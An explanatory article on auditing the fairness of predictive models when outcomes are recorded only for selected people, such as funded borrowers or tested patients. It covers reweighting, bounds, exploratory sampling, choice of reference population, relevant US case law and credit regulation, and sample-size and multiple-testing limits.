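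The assumption, called "sub-class-conditional invariance", is that people with the same outcome fall into clusters. For example, people who repay their loans might include a cluster of older people with long credit histories and a cluster of recent graduates with short ones. The labelled data may contain too many people from one cluster and too few from another, but the labelled people within each cluster must have the same mix of features as that cluster has in the full population. Protected groups contain the same clusters in different proportions.

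The method assumes that features follow a normal distribution within each cluster. An algorithm fits the clusters to both samples together and estimates how common each cluster is in the labelled data and in the full population. The method then weights each labelled repayer by how common their features are among the group's repayers in the full population, relative to the labelled data.

Suppose the clusters in the lending example are high and low scorers. High scorers make up 80% of the disadvantaged group's recorded repayers but 40% of all its repayers, so they get a weight of 0.5. Low scorers make up 20% of recorded repayers but 60% of all repayers, so they get a weight of 3. The weighted true positive rate is (40 × 0.5) / (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 3), or 40%. The weights have the same 1 to 6 ratio as before, but the lender didn't need to know how the old policy chose borrowers to calculate them.

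De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested the method on synthetic datasets of 25,000 cases each, with outcomes recorded for half or a tenth of them. They measured gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values. Under the strongest selection, the average error without correction reached 25 to 40 percentage points. The error after correction rose only slightly as selection became stronger.

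One version of the method weights only the group's own labelled cases, while the other also uses cases from other groups. The first version performed poorly when a minority group made up 5% of a small labelled sample, or about 125 cases. Its estimates of the two error-rate gaps were then slightly worse than those of an earlier method that ignores selection bias.

These tests favoured the method, because the researchers generated the data from normally distributed clusters and told the algorithm how many there were. Real data may not have such clusters. If a bank picked the most reliable people within each cluster, the method would be biased too.

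The version that borrows cases from other groups works even if the labelled data don't record anyone's group. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues used it to audit MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a small genetic change causes disease. The labelled data came from ClinVar, a database that lists genetic variants found mainly in patients and often omits ancestry. The unlabelled data were 851,704 variants from the general population, each seen in only one ancestral group.

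The study compared variants from Europeans (excluding Finns) with variants from four other groups, at three thresholds. The largest gap in true positive rates was 1.1 points (56.6% for European variants against 55.5% for African and African American variants), and the largest gap in positive predictive values was 2.0 points. The researchers concluded the evidence of unfairness was minimal. Nobody knows the true gaps, so the result depends on the clusters being right. The comparison also leaves out variants that occur in more than one group, about 42% of those with ancestry data.

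### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate the range of gaps consistent with the records. The disadvantaged group has 50 funded borrowers who repaid, and the new model approves 40 of them. If the old policy refused up to 50 more creditworthy people, the group's true rate is at least 40 of 100, if the new model refuses them all, and at most 90 of 100, if it approves them all.

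The lender can narrow this range by running the new model on the refused applicants. In the example, the new model would refuse all of them, so the highest possible rate is 40 of 50. But the limit of 50 additional creditworthy people is an assumption, and without it the range is much wider.

| What the lender knows or assumes | Advantaged group's rate | Disadvantaged group's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
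| At most 20 and 50 refused applicants were creditworthy | 60% to 80% | 40% to 90% | −30 to +40 points |
| The same, and the new model refuses all of them | 60% to 75% | 40% to 80% | −20 to +35 points |
| The new model refuses all of them, with no limit on how many were creditworthy | 33% to 75% | 13% to 80% | −47 to +62 points |

None of these ranges shows which group the model serves worse. A sensitivity analysis can be more informative, because it shows how wrong an assumption must be to change the conclusion. Assuming refused low scorers would have repaid at the same rate in both groups, that rate would have to be as low as 1.8% for the gap to disappear, compared with 20% among funded low scorers. A lender that finds such a low rate implausible can be fairly confident that the model serves the disadvantaged group worse, even without knowing the exact size of the gap.

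Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automate this kind of analysis in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor draws a causal graph of how people enter the data and sets a limit on the share of the population that is missing. A solver then finds the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the records. The auditor needs each recorded person's group, outcome and prediction, but not their features.

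Fawkes and colleagues found that small problems with the data could make a fairness result meaningless. They trained a model on Adult, an income dataset, to have equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. When they allowed for up to 5% of the outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing, the worst-case disparity reached the highest value possible.

That result combines two problems, but missing people alone can greatly distort the measured gap when a group is small. Suppose 950 of 1,000 applicants have recorded outcomes, including 100 repayers from the disadvantaged group. The model approves 80% of the recorded repayers in each group, so the measured gap is zero. If the 50 missing applicants were all repayers from the disadvantaged group whom the model refuses, that group's true approval rate among repayers would be 80 of 150, or 53%. The true gap would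 then be 27 points, even though only 5% of applicants are missing.

Fawkes and colleagues also compared the robustness of fairness metrics across 14 benchmark datasets. On average, comparisons of approval rates, which don't require outcome data, were the most robust, and comparisons of predictive values were the most fragile. The ranking varied by dataset, and on some, including one on German credit, the gap in true positive rates was among the most fragile metrics.

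All of these bounds describe the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and then adding what is known about the setting, to see which assumptions determine the result.

### Collecting the missing outcomes

The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. Because the sample is random, hidden information can't bias the estimate.

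Suppose the lender in the example funds a random fifth of the applicants it refused, 20 from the advantaged group and 50 from the disadvantaged group. If 10 of those 50 repay, the lender would estimate that 50 of the 250 refused applicants in the disadvantaged group were creditworthy, with a 95% margin of error of about 25. That group's true positive rate would be between 32% and 53%. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the old policy worked.

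The cost can be high. If the lender earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $500 when one defaults, each of these 70 loans would lose $360 on average, or about $25,000 in total. The 125 applicants whom the new model approves would bring in only $7,500. The cost would be relatively lower for a larger lender, because the sample it needs doesn't grow in proportion to its number of applicants. Borrowers who default are also harmed, because they are left with debts and damaged credit records.

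A hospital could test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would otherwise leave untested. This is easier to justify for a blood test than for catheterisation, which carries risks.

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a way to limit the losses. Its algorithm uses an ordinary model for the kinds of applicants whose outcomes it has seen often enough. It also approves some applicants of less familiar kinds, but few enough that defaulters would not exceed a set share of all approvals even if all of these extra borrowers defaulted. For example, if that share is 15% and 7.5% of the borrowers approved by the ordinary model default, the lender could add up to 88 exploratory loans for every 1,000 ordinary ones.

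Every unfamiliar kind of applicant has some chance of approval, which satisfies positivity. The lender sets these chances, so it can calculate inverse-probability weights without guessing how officers made their decisions.

Keswani and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of lending with census data on about 251,000 Californians. They used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for repayment and assumed the same $200 profit and $500 loss. Versions of their algorithm earned 1% to 6% less than an ideal model trained on a random sample of everyone. The version with the most fairness constraints had an average gap of 6 percentage points in true positive rates between black and white people. The gap was 12 points for the ideal model and 11 for a model retrained only on people it had accepted.

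On a much smaller German credit dataset, the algorithm earned 3% to 34% less than the ideal model. Earnings varied so much between runs that these costs are uncertain for both datasets. The simulations also leave out the harm to borrowers who default. They tested whether exploration produces a better model, so they don't show how many exploratory loans an auditor would need to measure a gap precisely.

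### Explaining a gap with controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose another use of weights, which they call controlled evaluation. It helps explain why a model performs differently for one group, but it doesn't estimate how large the gap is in the full population.

The auditor chooses a control variable V, such as the features, the outcome or the score. They then weight everyone in the data, from all groups, by the probability that someone with the same V belongs to group a. This gives the weighted data the same mix of V as the group. The statistic is

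T_a = the metric in group a − the metric in the weighted population

If T_a is zero, the group's different mix of V can account for its different performance. These weights are always between 0 and 1, so unlike inverse-probability weights, they can't become extreme.

At the second bank, the model approves 63% of the disadvantaged group's repayers, compared with 72.5% of all repayers. Suppose the bank uses credit history as V and, for simplicity, calculates the weights among repayers only. In the disadvantaged group, 80% of repayers have short credit histories. Across both groups, the model approves 91% of repayers with long histories and 54% of those with short ones. The weighted rate is therefore 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.54, or 61.4%. This makes T_a +1.6 points, so credit history accounts for the group's lower rate.

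Even with this result, the gap between the groups is still 19 points. The 1.6-point figure understates the disadvantaged group's 5-point lead among people with similar histories, because the weighted population includes that group's own members.

When V is the score, a nonzero T_a means that sufficiency fails. When V is the features and the model doesn't use group membership, T_a tests whether people with the same features have the same outcome rate in every group.

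Pfohl and colleagues tried this on their Californian census models of income and public health insurance, in the versions that did not use race or ethnicity. Differences in features explained much more of the variation in performance for income than for insurance. For insurance, performance differences generally remained after controlling for features, and sufficiency failed for nearly every racial and ethnic group.

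For income, sufficiency failed for a combined group of Native American and Pacific Islander people, who made up about 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity to the model didn't solve this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fit this group poorly because the group was small. They did not use the census's survey weights, so the results may not represent California's population.

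They also warn that controlled evaluation can make a badly fitted model look acceptable. Suppose the second bank replaced its model with a rule that approves everyone with a long credit history and refuses everyone with a short one. The rule would approve 80% of the advantaged group's repayers and 20% of the disadvantaged group's, a gap of 60 points. But people with the same history would get the same decision whatever their group, so T_a would be zero. An auditor who looked only at T_a would blame the groups' different credit histories, even though a better model could identify many of the short-history repayers whom this rule refuses.

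## Which population an audit should describe

Estimating a gap for the full population requires either assumptions that nobody can check or making loans that lose money, so an auditor should first decide whether that gap is the one to report. Fawkes and colleagues use the term "reference population" for the population on which an auditor would ideally compute a metric. They argue that it should at least be the population on which the organisation deploys the model. Beyond that, they think the choice depends on the model's task.

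### The case for a narrower population

Suppose a clinic uses a score for ten-year heart attack risk to decide who gets a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Anyone who has already had a heart attack gets the drug whatever their score. Each group has 100 people who would have a heart attack within ten years without treatment.

| People who will have a heart attack | Advantaged group flagged | Disadvantaged group flagged | Gap |
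|---|---|---|---|
| Had one before, so the score doesn't matter | 80 of 80 (100%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 points |
| Never had one, so the score decides | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | +30 points |
| Everyone | 94 of 100 (94%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | +6 points |

The 6-point gap is correct but nearly useless, because four-fifths of the people it covers would get a statin whatever their score. Among those whose treatment depends on the score, the model misses twice as many people in the disadvantaged group as in the other group. Narrowing the population can therefore make a model look worse, not just better.

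Another argument for restriction is that a fair comparison needs people in similar circumstances. *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "allowable" for the characteristics on which an investigator should make the groups alike. When the outcome is a treatment, these are the factors that ought to decide who gets it, such as clinical need. When the outcome is a person's health, they are factors that don't contribute to the disadvantaged group's worse results. For example, if black patients are younger on average and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages, the age difference could hide the effect of having fewer pharmacies or less access to healthy food nearby, which comparing patients of the same age would reveal.

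A lender can make a similar argument about a single policy change. The first bank's plan to raise its threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 affects only applicants who score 0.3. They include 54 of the advantaged group's 479 creditworthy past borrowers (11.3%) and 18 of the disadvantaged group's 158 (11.4%). The near-zero gap among past borrowers is therefore the right measure of whether the new threshold would cut off one group's good customers more often than the other's. Tests of marginal borrowers are likewise limited to people whom the decision could affect. Among all creditworthy applicants, the old threshold already produced a gap of 16.8 points, and the new one would reduce it slightly, to 15.

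### What a narrower population leaves out

Whether the bank sets its threshold at 0.3 or 0.5, it refuses the same 42 of the disadvantaged group's 200 creditworthy applicants and the same 21 of the advantaged group's 500. A threshold of 0.1 would admit 16 of the 42 and 15 of the 21. Whether a decision "could affect" someone therefore depends on which decisions the bank is willing to consider. If it audits only the people its old rule admitted, it can't discover that the old rule caused the disparity.

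The clinic can make the same mistake. Suppose it can calculate a score only for patients who have had a cholesterol test, so untested patients aren't offered a statin, just like patients with low scores. Consider 100 people in each group who have never had a heart attack but will have one without treatment. Doctors have tested 90 of them in the advantaged group and 50 in the disadvantaged group, and 70% of those tested in each group score high enough to be offered a statin. The gap is zero among tested patients, but among all 200 people, the clinic offers a statin to 63% of the advantaged group and 35% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 28 points.

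People with a previous heart attack get the statin without needing the score, while untested patients don't get it, although leaving out either group can look like an eligibility rule. Jackson and colleagues point out that limiting a study to eligible people makes the groups alike on whatever determines eligibility, which in effect treats those criteria as allowable. An auditor who restricts the data to S = 1 therefore assumes that the groups may fairly differ in how often S = 1. That assumption is reasonable when people are excluded for a previous heart attack, which is a matter of clinical need, but hard to defend when they are excluded for lacking a test that the clinic could have ordered. When the data cover only past borrowers, it is reasonable only if the old lending policy was fair, which the audit may be meant to determine.

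The Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity in healthcare, which Jackson and colleagues quote, excludes differences due to clinical needs, preferences and "access-related factors". A clinic could therefore argue that it isn't responsible for patients who never reach it. That argument is much weaker for patients who are already registered with the clinic but whom its doctors didn't test.

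### The target study

Jackson and colleagues suggest settling these questions by describing the study one would run if there were no practical obstacles, then imitating it with existing records. The investigator specifies the groups, the eligibility rules, the enrolment period, the allowable characteristics and the length of follow-up. The investigator also picks a standard population, whose mix of allowable characteristics both groups must match. The choice of standard population can change the size and even the sign of the measured disparity, as the choice of reference weights did at the second bank.

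Their example is a health system that wants to compare blood pressure control in black and white patients. To illustrate selection, they suppose that it knows the results only for patients who enrolled in an online portal. They describe four designs, each with a rough equivalent in a lending audit.

| Design | Whose disparity it measures | Rough equivalent in lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portal users as they are | Past borrowers |
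| 2 | All patients, whether or not they use the portal | All applicants |
| 3 | Patients who don't use the portal | Refused applicants |
| 4 | Portal users, if enrolment no longer depended on both race and risk factors such as income | The borrowers a different lending policy would have funded |

Every design uses outcomes from portal users. Designs 2 and 3 reweight those outcomes to represent other patients. This requires assumptions like those behind inverse-probability weighting, and these assumptions fail if using the portal itself improves blood pressure. Design 4 allows for such an effect but requires a hypothetical intervention that changes who enrols.

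Design 1 is the default because Jackson and colleagues think a disparity produced by selection sometimes belongs in the measure. Suppose black and white people in a city have equally severe high blood pressure on average, but doctors send black patients to a specialist clinic only when they are sicker than the white patients they send.

| Clinic's patients | Mild cases | Severe cases | Blood pressure under control |
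|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70%, of whom 80% have it under control | 30%, of whom 50% do | 71% |
| Black | 30%, of whom 80% have it under control | 70%, of whom 50% do | 59% |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from who reaches the clinic. Many statisticians would call it a bias and try to remove it, but Jackson and colleagues give three reasons for keeping such a gap in the measurement. The clinic's patients are a real population with shared circumstances, so the gap describes something that exists. It also fits common definitions of a health disparity, because selection has left the disadvantaged group with worse results. Finally, the gap could be reduced, in this case by referring black patients earlier.

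They add that selection can favour the disadvantaged group and mask disparities from other sources, in which case investigators may choose to exclude the effect of selection. In the funded-loans example, selection favoured the disadvantaged group in this way, giving it a false 5-point lead.

This rule is lopsided because auditors count the effect of selection when it widens a gap but may remove it when it narrows one. That suits a health department looking for harm to disadvantaged patients. It works less well when a lender and its critics both have to accept the result. In that case, the auditor would do better to publish the gap with and without the effect of selection.

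### Applicants, discouraged people and residents

The full population for a lending model is everyone who applies, but earlier selection also shapes who applies. Fawkes and colleagues ask whether an employer should audit its hiring model on its own applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. They cite work by Dai and co-authors showing that people may choose where to apply based on their chances of success. A firm that "women candidates know not to apply to" can then give fair treatment to the few women who do apply, and an audit of its applicants would find nothing wrong.

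In this invented lending example, each group has 100 creditworthy people who want a loan:

| Creditworthy people with a loan, as a share of | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 64 of 80 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 points |
| Creditworthy people who want a loan | 64 of 100 (64%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | +32 points |
| All creditworthy residents | 64 of 200 (32%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | +12 points |

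Counting all residents adds people who don't want to borrow, and they dilute the gap much as people with previous heart attacks did at the clinic. The widest population therefore gives neither the largest gap nor the most useful one. The middle row is best for measuring equal access to credit, but it is also the hardest to calculate because the lender has no record of people who wanted a loan but didn't ask for one.

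Another weakness of the top row is that a lender can improve the figures there by discouraging people from applying. If the eight creditworthy applicants the lender refuses in the disadvantaged group stopped applying, its true positive rate for that group would rise from 80% to 100% without it making any more loans.

### Two employment cases

American courts have also had to choose between populations, mostly in employment cases. *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982, reproduced on FindLaw) began when four black state employees, who had worked provisionally as supervisors for nearly two years, failed a written test they needed to pass to keep the job. Before the trial, the state promoted some of the candidates who had passed, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme.

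| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | about 206 (80%) |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |

The state argued that its "bottom line" favoured black candidates, so nobody could challenge the test. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that a fair overall result does not stop employees from making an initial case of discrimination or give the employer a defence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on job discrimination, protects each person's opportunity to compete, and promoting other black candidates did not give that opportunity to the four who had failed. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills the job required.

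Justice Powell's dissent makes the best argument for judging a selection process by its bottom line, meaning its overall results. Disparate-impact claims challenge a neutral rule because it shuts out a disproportionate share of one group. Powell argued that employees who rely on group figures from one stage can't stop the employer from answering with group figures for the whole process.

*Teal* supports auditing each stage on everyone who reaches it. An auditor who looked only at candidates who passed would see black candidates promoted more than twice as often as white ones, and would miss the barrier that the case was about. But the Court compared pass rates, and these, like approval rates, can't show whether equal opportunity fails.

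*Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) concerned which population a school district's teachers should be compared with. The federal government accused the district, in the St Louis area, of discriminating against black teachers. The trial court compared the share of the district's teachers who were black with the share of its pupils who were. The appeals court considered that comparison irrelevant and, according to U.S. Reports, instead used teachers in the city and county of St Louis, 15.4% of whom were black. In the district, 1.4% of teachers were black in one school year and 1.8% in the next.

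The Supreme Court agreed that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. But as the summary on Justia explains, it set the ruling aside because the district deserved a chance to respond with figures on its recent hiring, such as how many black applicants it had hired. The trial court also had to decide which area counted as the labour market. In its brief, the Hazelwood School District argued that it had hired black applicants at a higher rate than applicants in general, so comparisons with the applicants and with the labour market gave opposite results. Justice White (1977) joined the decision but expressed reservations about its relative neglect of applicant data, in a separate opinion in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* that covered both cases.

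*Hazelwood* therefore starts with a population wider than applicants but narrower than residents, and lets the employer respond with data on its applicants. In lending, the comparable starting population would be creditworthy people in the lender's market. Applicant data are a less convincing response if the lender's own reputation or marketing determined who applied.

### Discouraged applicants in American credit law

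Neither case binds lenders directly, because both interpret Title VII. Since 2015, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit, allows them. In Regulation B, which implements ECOA, regulators had long read the act to allow these claims, because congressional reports from the 1970s treated the Title VII cases as a guide.

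In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the "effects test" from the regulation and added a statement that ECOA does not provide for one. For a car loan or a credit card, an argument modelled on *Teal* therefore no longer has any support in Regulation B. A neutral lending rule is still illegal if the lender intended it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

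The same rule narrowed the protection for people who never apply. ECOA forbids discrimination only against an "applicant". In 1975, the Federal Reserve added a ban on discouraging people from applying, because a lender could otherwise evade the law by, for example, posting a sign saying that only people under 65 could have credit. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2024. The 2026 rule keeps the ban and still covers prospective applicants, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) calls interesting because the statute mentions only applicants. However, the ban now covers only words and images that a lender directs at applicants or prospective applicants. It applies only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that the words or images would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because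 of a protected characteristic.

Decisions about where to open branches, advertise or hold community events no longer count as discouragement, and neither does encouraging one group to apply while ignoring another. Lenders' groups told the CFPB that these were routine business decisions and that the old rule had restricted lawful speech. The CFPB accepted that some people may not apply for credit as a result, or may not know about every lender's products, and that older, minority and low-income customers rely more on branches. One commenter warned that lenders who want to discriminate will have a reason to keep people from applying, because federal mortgage data include refusals but not people who never applied.

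Two lawsuits are challenging the new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026. In the earlier one, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments will continue until January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October. Rouzer (2026) says in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' side, that the old protections had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when choosing where to open branches or advertise.

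If the rule survives, lenders will have less legal reason to count people discouraged from applying. These people will still lack loans, so an audit of access has to count them whether or not the lender is liable.

### Matching the population to the question

An auditor can choose the population by asking what the result is for.

| Question | Population | For loans | For statins |
|---|---|---|---|
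| Does the model work equally well for both groups? | Everyone whose treatment depends on the score | All applicants the model scores | Patients with a score and no previous heart attack |
| Is the decision process fair? | Everyone who enters the process, at each stage and overall | All applicants, including those a loan officer turns away before scoring | All the clinic's patients who could benefit from a statin, tested or not |
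| Do the groups have equal access to the service? | Everyone who needs the service and would qualify for it | Creditworthy people in the lender's market who want a loan | Everyone in the area who could benefit from a statin |

The table omits past borrowers. They are the right population for a question about existing customers, such as which of them a higher threshold would exclude, but not for auditing a model that will score every applicant. An audit can't use sufficiency to answer the question about access, because people who never apply have no score.

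The right remedy also depends on which of the three populations shows the disparity. In the example with 100 would-be borrowers in each group, the model approves 80% of creditworthy applicants from both, so a new model would do little to close the 32-point gap in access. The lender would have to find out why 60 creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group never applied, compared with 20 in the advantaged group.

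## Running and reporting an audit

After choosing the population, the auditor writes it down, along with the groups and the metric, before calculating anything. In the funded-loans example, the gap is −5 points among past borrowers and +20 among all applicants. An auditor who sees both numbers before writing down the population can easily find a reason to prefer one.

The choice of metric depends mostly on how people use the score. *KAISEN* chooses metrics for three hospital models on this basis. For a sepsis alarm, it prioritizes missed cases because every hour's delay in treatment lowers the chance of survival. For a model that predicts death in hospital, it prioritizes calibration because doctors use the probability itself when they discuss care with families.

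### From the population to the result

The funded-loans lender wants to know whether its new model finds creditworthy applicants equally well in both groups, so its population is everyone who applies. The auditor then charts who drops out between that population and the data, separately for each group. Suppose that some people also start the lender's online form and give up:

| Stage | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
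|---|---|---|
| Started an application | 300 | 500 |
| Finished it, so the model could score them | 275 (92%) | 350 (70%) |
| Received a loan under the old policy | 175 (64%) | 100 (29%) |
| Repaid, so they count towards the true positive rate | 80 | 50 |

Each percentage is a share of the row above. Totals alone would show only that the lender funded 44% of the people who finished the form. Splitting that figure by group gives 64% and 29%, an early sign that a gap among past borrowers may mislead. The chart also shows that 175 people gave up on the form, 150 of them from the disadvantaged group. Weighting can't correct for their absence because the lender has no usable record of them, so its estimates cover only finished applications.

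Next, the auditor works out how people probably got into the data. The old lending rules and the loan officers who applied them are better evidence of this than the records. Here we assume the old policy had no strict cut-off and used no hidden information, so inverse-probability weighting is defensible. Otherwise, the auditor would need bounds or trial loans.

The auditor can then put both results side by side:

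| | Past borrowers | All applicants (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each low scorer who repaid | 1 in both groups | 2 (advantaged), 6 (disadvantaged) |
| True positive rate, advantaged group | 75% | 60% |
| True positive rate, disadvantaged group | 80% | 40% |
| Gap | −5 points | +20 points |
| 95% interval | −20 to +10 | −1 to +41 |
| 95% interval with ten times as many records | −9.6 to −0.4 | +13.5 to +26.5 |

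These intervals treat the weights as known, so they are slightly too narrow. A larger sample does not correct the bias from auditing only past borrowers. In the last row, which has ten times the records, the interval for past borrowers no longer includes zero, so an audit limited to them would report a statistically significant lead for the group that is actually 20 points behind.

Finally, the auditor states what would reverse the sign of the gap. Assuming the estimate for the advantaged group is right, the sign changes only if 16 or fewer of the disadvantaged group's 250 refused low scorers would have repaid, instead of the estimated 50. The confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility because it reflects only sampling error.

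### How many people an audit needs

The 95% margin of error on a gap in true positive rates is roughly

1.96 × √(TPR_a × (1 − TPR_a) / n_a + TPR_b × (1 − TPR_b) / n_b)

where n_a and n_b count only the people in the data with Y = 1. If the true positive rate is about 0.8 in both groups, the margins are:

| People with Y = 1 in each group | 95% margin on the gap | Smallest gap the audit would detect 80% of the time |
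|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 22 points |
| 200 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

The last column uses 2.8 instead of 1.96 because a true gap equal to the margin would reach significance only about half the time.

The size of the smaller group limits how precisely an audit can measure a disparity. With 50 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, the margin of error on the disparity is 11 percentage points, and increasing the larger group to a million would still leave it at 11. Audits of rare outcomes need more people. If 1% of patients have a disease, an audit needs outcomes for 100,000 patients in each group to include 1,000 cases.

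Published audits often use small samples. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), in one comparison, measures true positive rates by race using 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other. If both rates are 0.8, the margin of error for the difference is about 18 points. The real margin is probably wider, because the stays came from only 38 and 24 patients, and stays by the same patient are not independent.

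The paper mainly examines whether audit results stay the same when a computer runs the same model differently, such as at lower numerical precision. It compared each gap with a 5-point limit. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. An auditor who reports only a pass or fail hides whether the interval contained the limit.

Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues worked out where this happens for approval rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). If a model refuses 30% of people overall, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must be refused before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it refuses 50%, at least 9 of the 10 must be refused. If it refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches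 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone". Differences in true positive rates are even harder to test, because only the group's creditworthy members count.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines a score that counts only the part of a gap that exceeds its margin of error. A 20-point gap with a margin of 16 scores 4, while a 10-point gap with a margin of 3.5 scores 6.5. The score helps an auditor decide where to look first, but a group can score zero because the model is fair or because the sample is tiny. An auditor should therefore describe a group that scores zero as unresolved unless its margin of error is small.

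With very large samples, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. It uses one test for formal certification, where a false accusation is the more serious error, and another for early screening, where missing a problem is worse. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and one group's true positive rate is 0.8, an ordinary one-sided test would certify a violation at a measured gap of about 8 points with 1,000 positives per group, and about 20 points with 50.

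Their tests also require the auditor to say beforehand which group is worse off. This is risky with selected data, because a test for harm to the disadvantaged group would find none among the lender's past borrowers, where that group appears to be better off.

A tolerance can also help show that a gap is small. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's evaluation of its own system for deciding whether an insurer should approve treatment. Error rates differed by no more than about 1 percentage point between groups, and the confidence intervals stayed within a tolerance of 5 points either way. For sex, age and socioeconomic status, the evaluation also had more than an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. This is much stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone, but it covers all errors together rather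 than missed approvals specifically.

### Searching many subsets

An auditor who checks enough subsets will find a large gap somewhere, even if the model has no true gap. Suppose there is no true gap in any ward of a hospital, and each ward's data include 50 sick patients from each group. The measured gap in any one ward has a 5% chance of exceeding 16 points. Across 20 wards, there is a 64% chance that at least one gap exceeds 16 points, and the largest gap will typically be about 17 points. Across 100 such subsets, the largest gap will typically be about 22 points.

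The simplest protection against chance disparities is to name a few subsets in advance, for reasons unrelated to the results. The margin of error for each subset then stays close to its usual size. An auditor who wants to search for disparities can use half the data to find suspicious subsets and the other half to test them.

Correcting for the number of tests is the usual alternative. Under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, a gap in one of the 20 wards would have to exceed about 24 points instead of 16. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which both Tang and colleagues and *KAISEN* use, is less strict. It ranks the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It then flags every subset up to the last one whose p-value is no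 higher than its threshold. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subsets, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm. Tang and colleagues prove their version for groups that don't overlap, so their proof doesn't cover an audit that tests both women and black women.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) weights each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. The noise in a group's measured rate grows as the group shrinks, but its weight shrinks faster, so tiny groups can't dominate the result by chance. The weighting also reduces the influence of real disparities in small groups. A group that makes up 40% of the population and is 10 points below the overall rate scores 4, while a group that makes up 1% and is 40 points below scores 0.4. Ferrara and colleagues quote an objection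 by Gohar and Cheng that size weighting may leave small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly.

Weighting gaps by group size is a reasonable way to rank the results of a broad search, but a bad way to decide whether a model passes the audit. The auditor should also report the unweighted gap for any small group that is important because of the law or the model's purpose, with its uncertainty interval, even if that interval is wide.

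### Audits that fail without showing it

When an audit finds no disparity, the model may be fair, the sample may have been too small, or the auditor may have looked in the wrong place. *KAISEN* shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. It runs an audit on simulated patients with 16 diseases, so the true source of every disparity is known, and then violates the audit's assumptions.

One part of the audit is meant to determine whether a disparity comes from the model or from wrong labels. It changes the features thought to be proxies for group membership and measures how the predictions change. With the right features, it classified all 144 test cases correctly. With unrelated features, it was wrong in all 48 runs. The model caused a disparity in every run, but the audit reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in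 the output distinguished these runs from sound ones, so an auditor has to choose the features in advance, justify them and publish the list.

Small samples caused the other silent failure. *KAISEN* measures the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates:

| Characteristic | Average gap | People with the disease in the smallest category | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
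|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70 points | 3 | 102 points | Not tested |
| Area deprivation | 54 points | 7 | 67 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The audit could not reliably have detected an age gap below 33 points, so the age result is less reassuring than it looks. For race and insurance combined, it could not reliably have detected even the largest possible gap. For 12 of the 15 single characteristics, the average gap was smaller than the minimum the audit could reliably detect for that characteristic.

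The minimum is only a rough guide, because area deprivation fell below it and was still significant for every disease. *KAISEN* recommends printing the number of positive cases in the smallest category, and the smallest detectable gap, next to every result. This is still sensible and takes little effort. The exact figures in *KAISEN* come from invented patients and don't indicate how large such gaps are in real hospitals.

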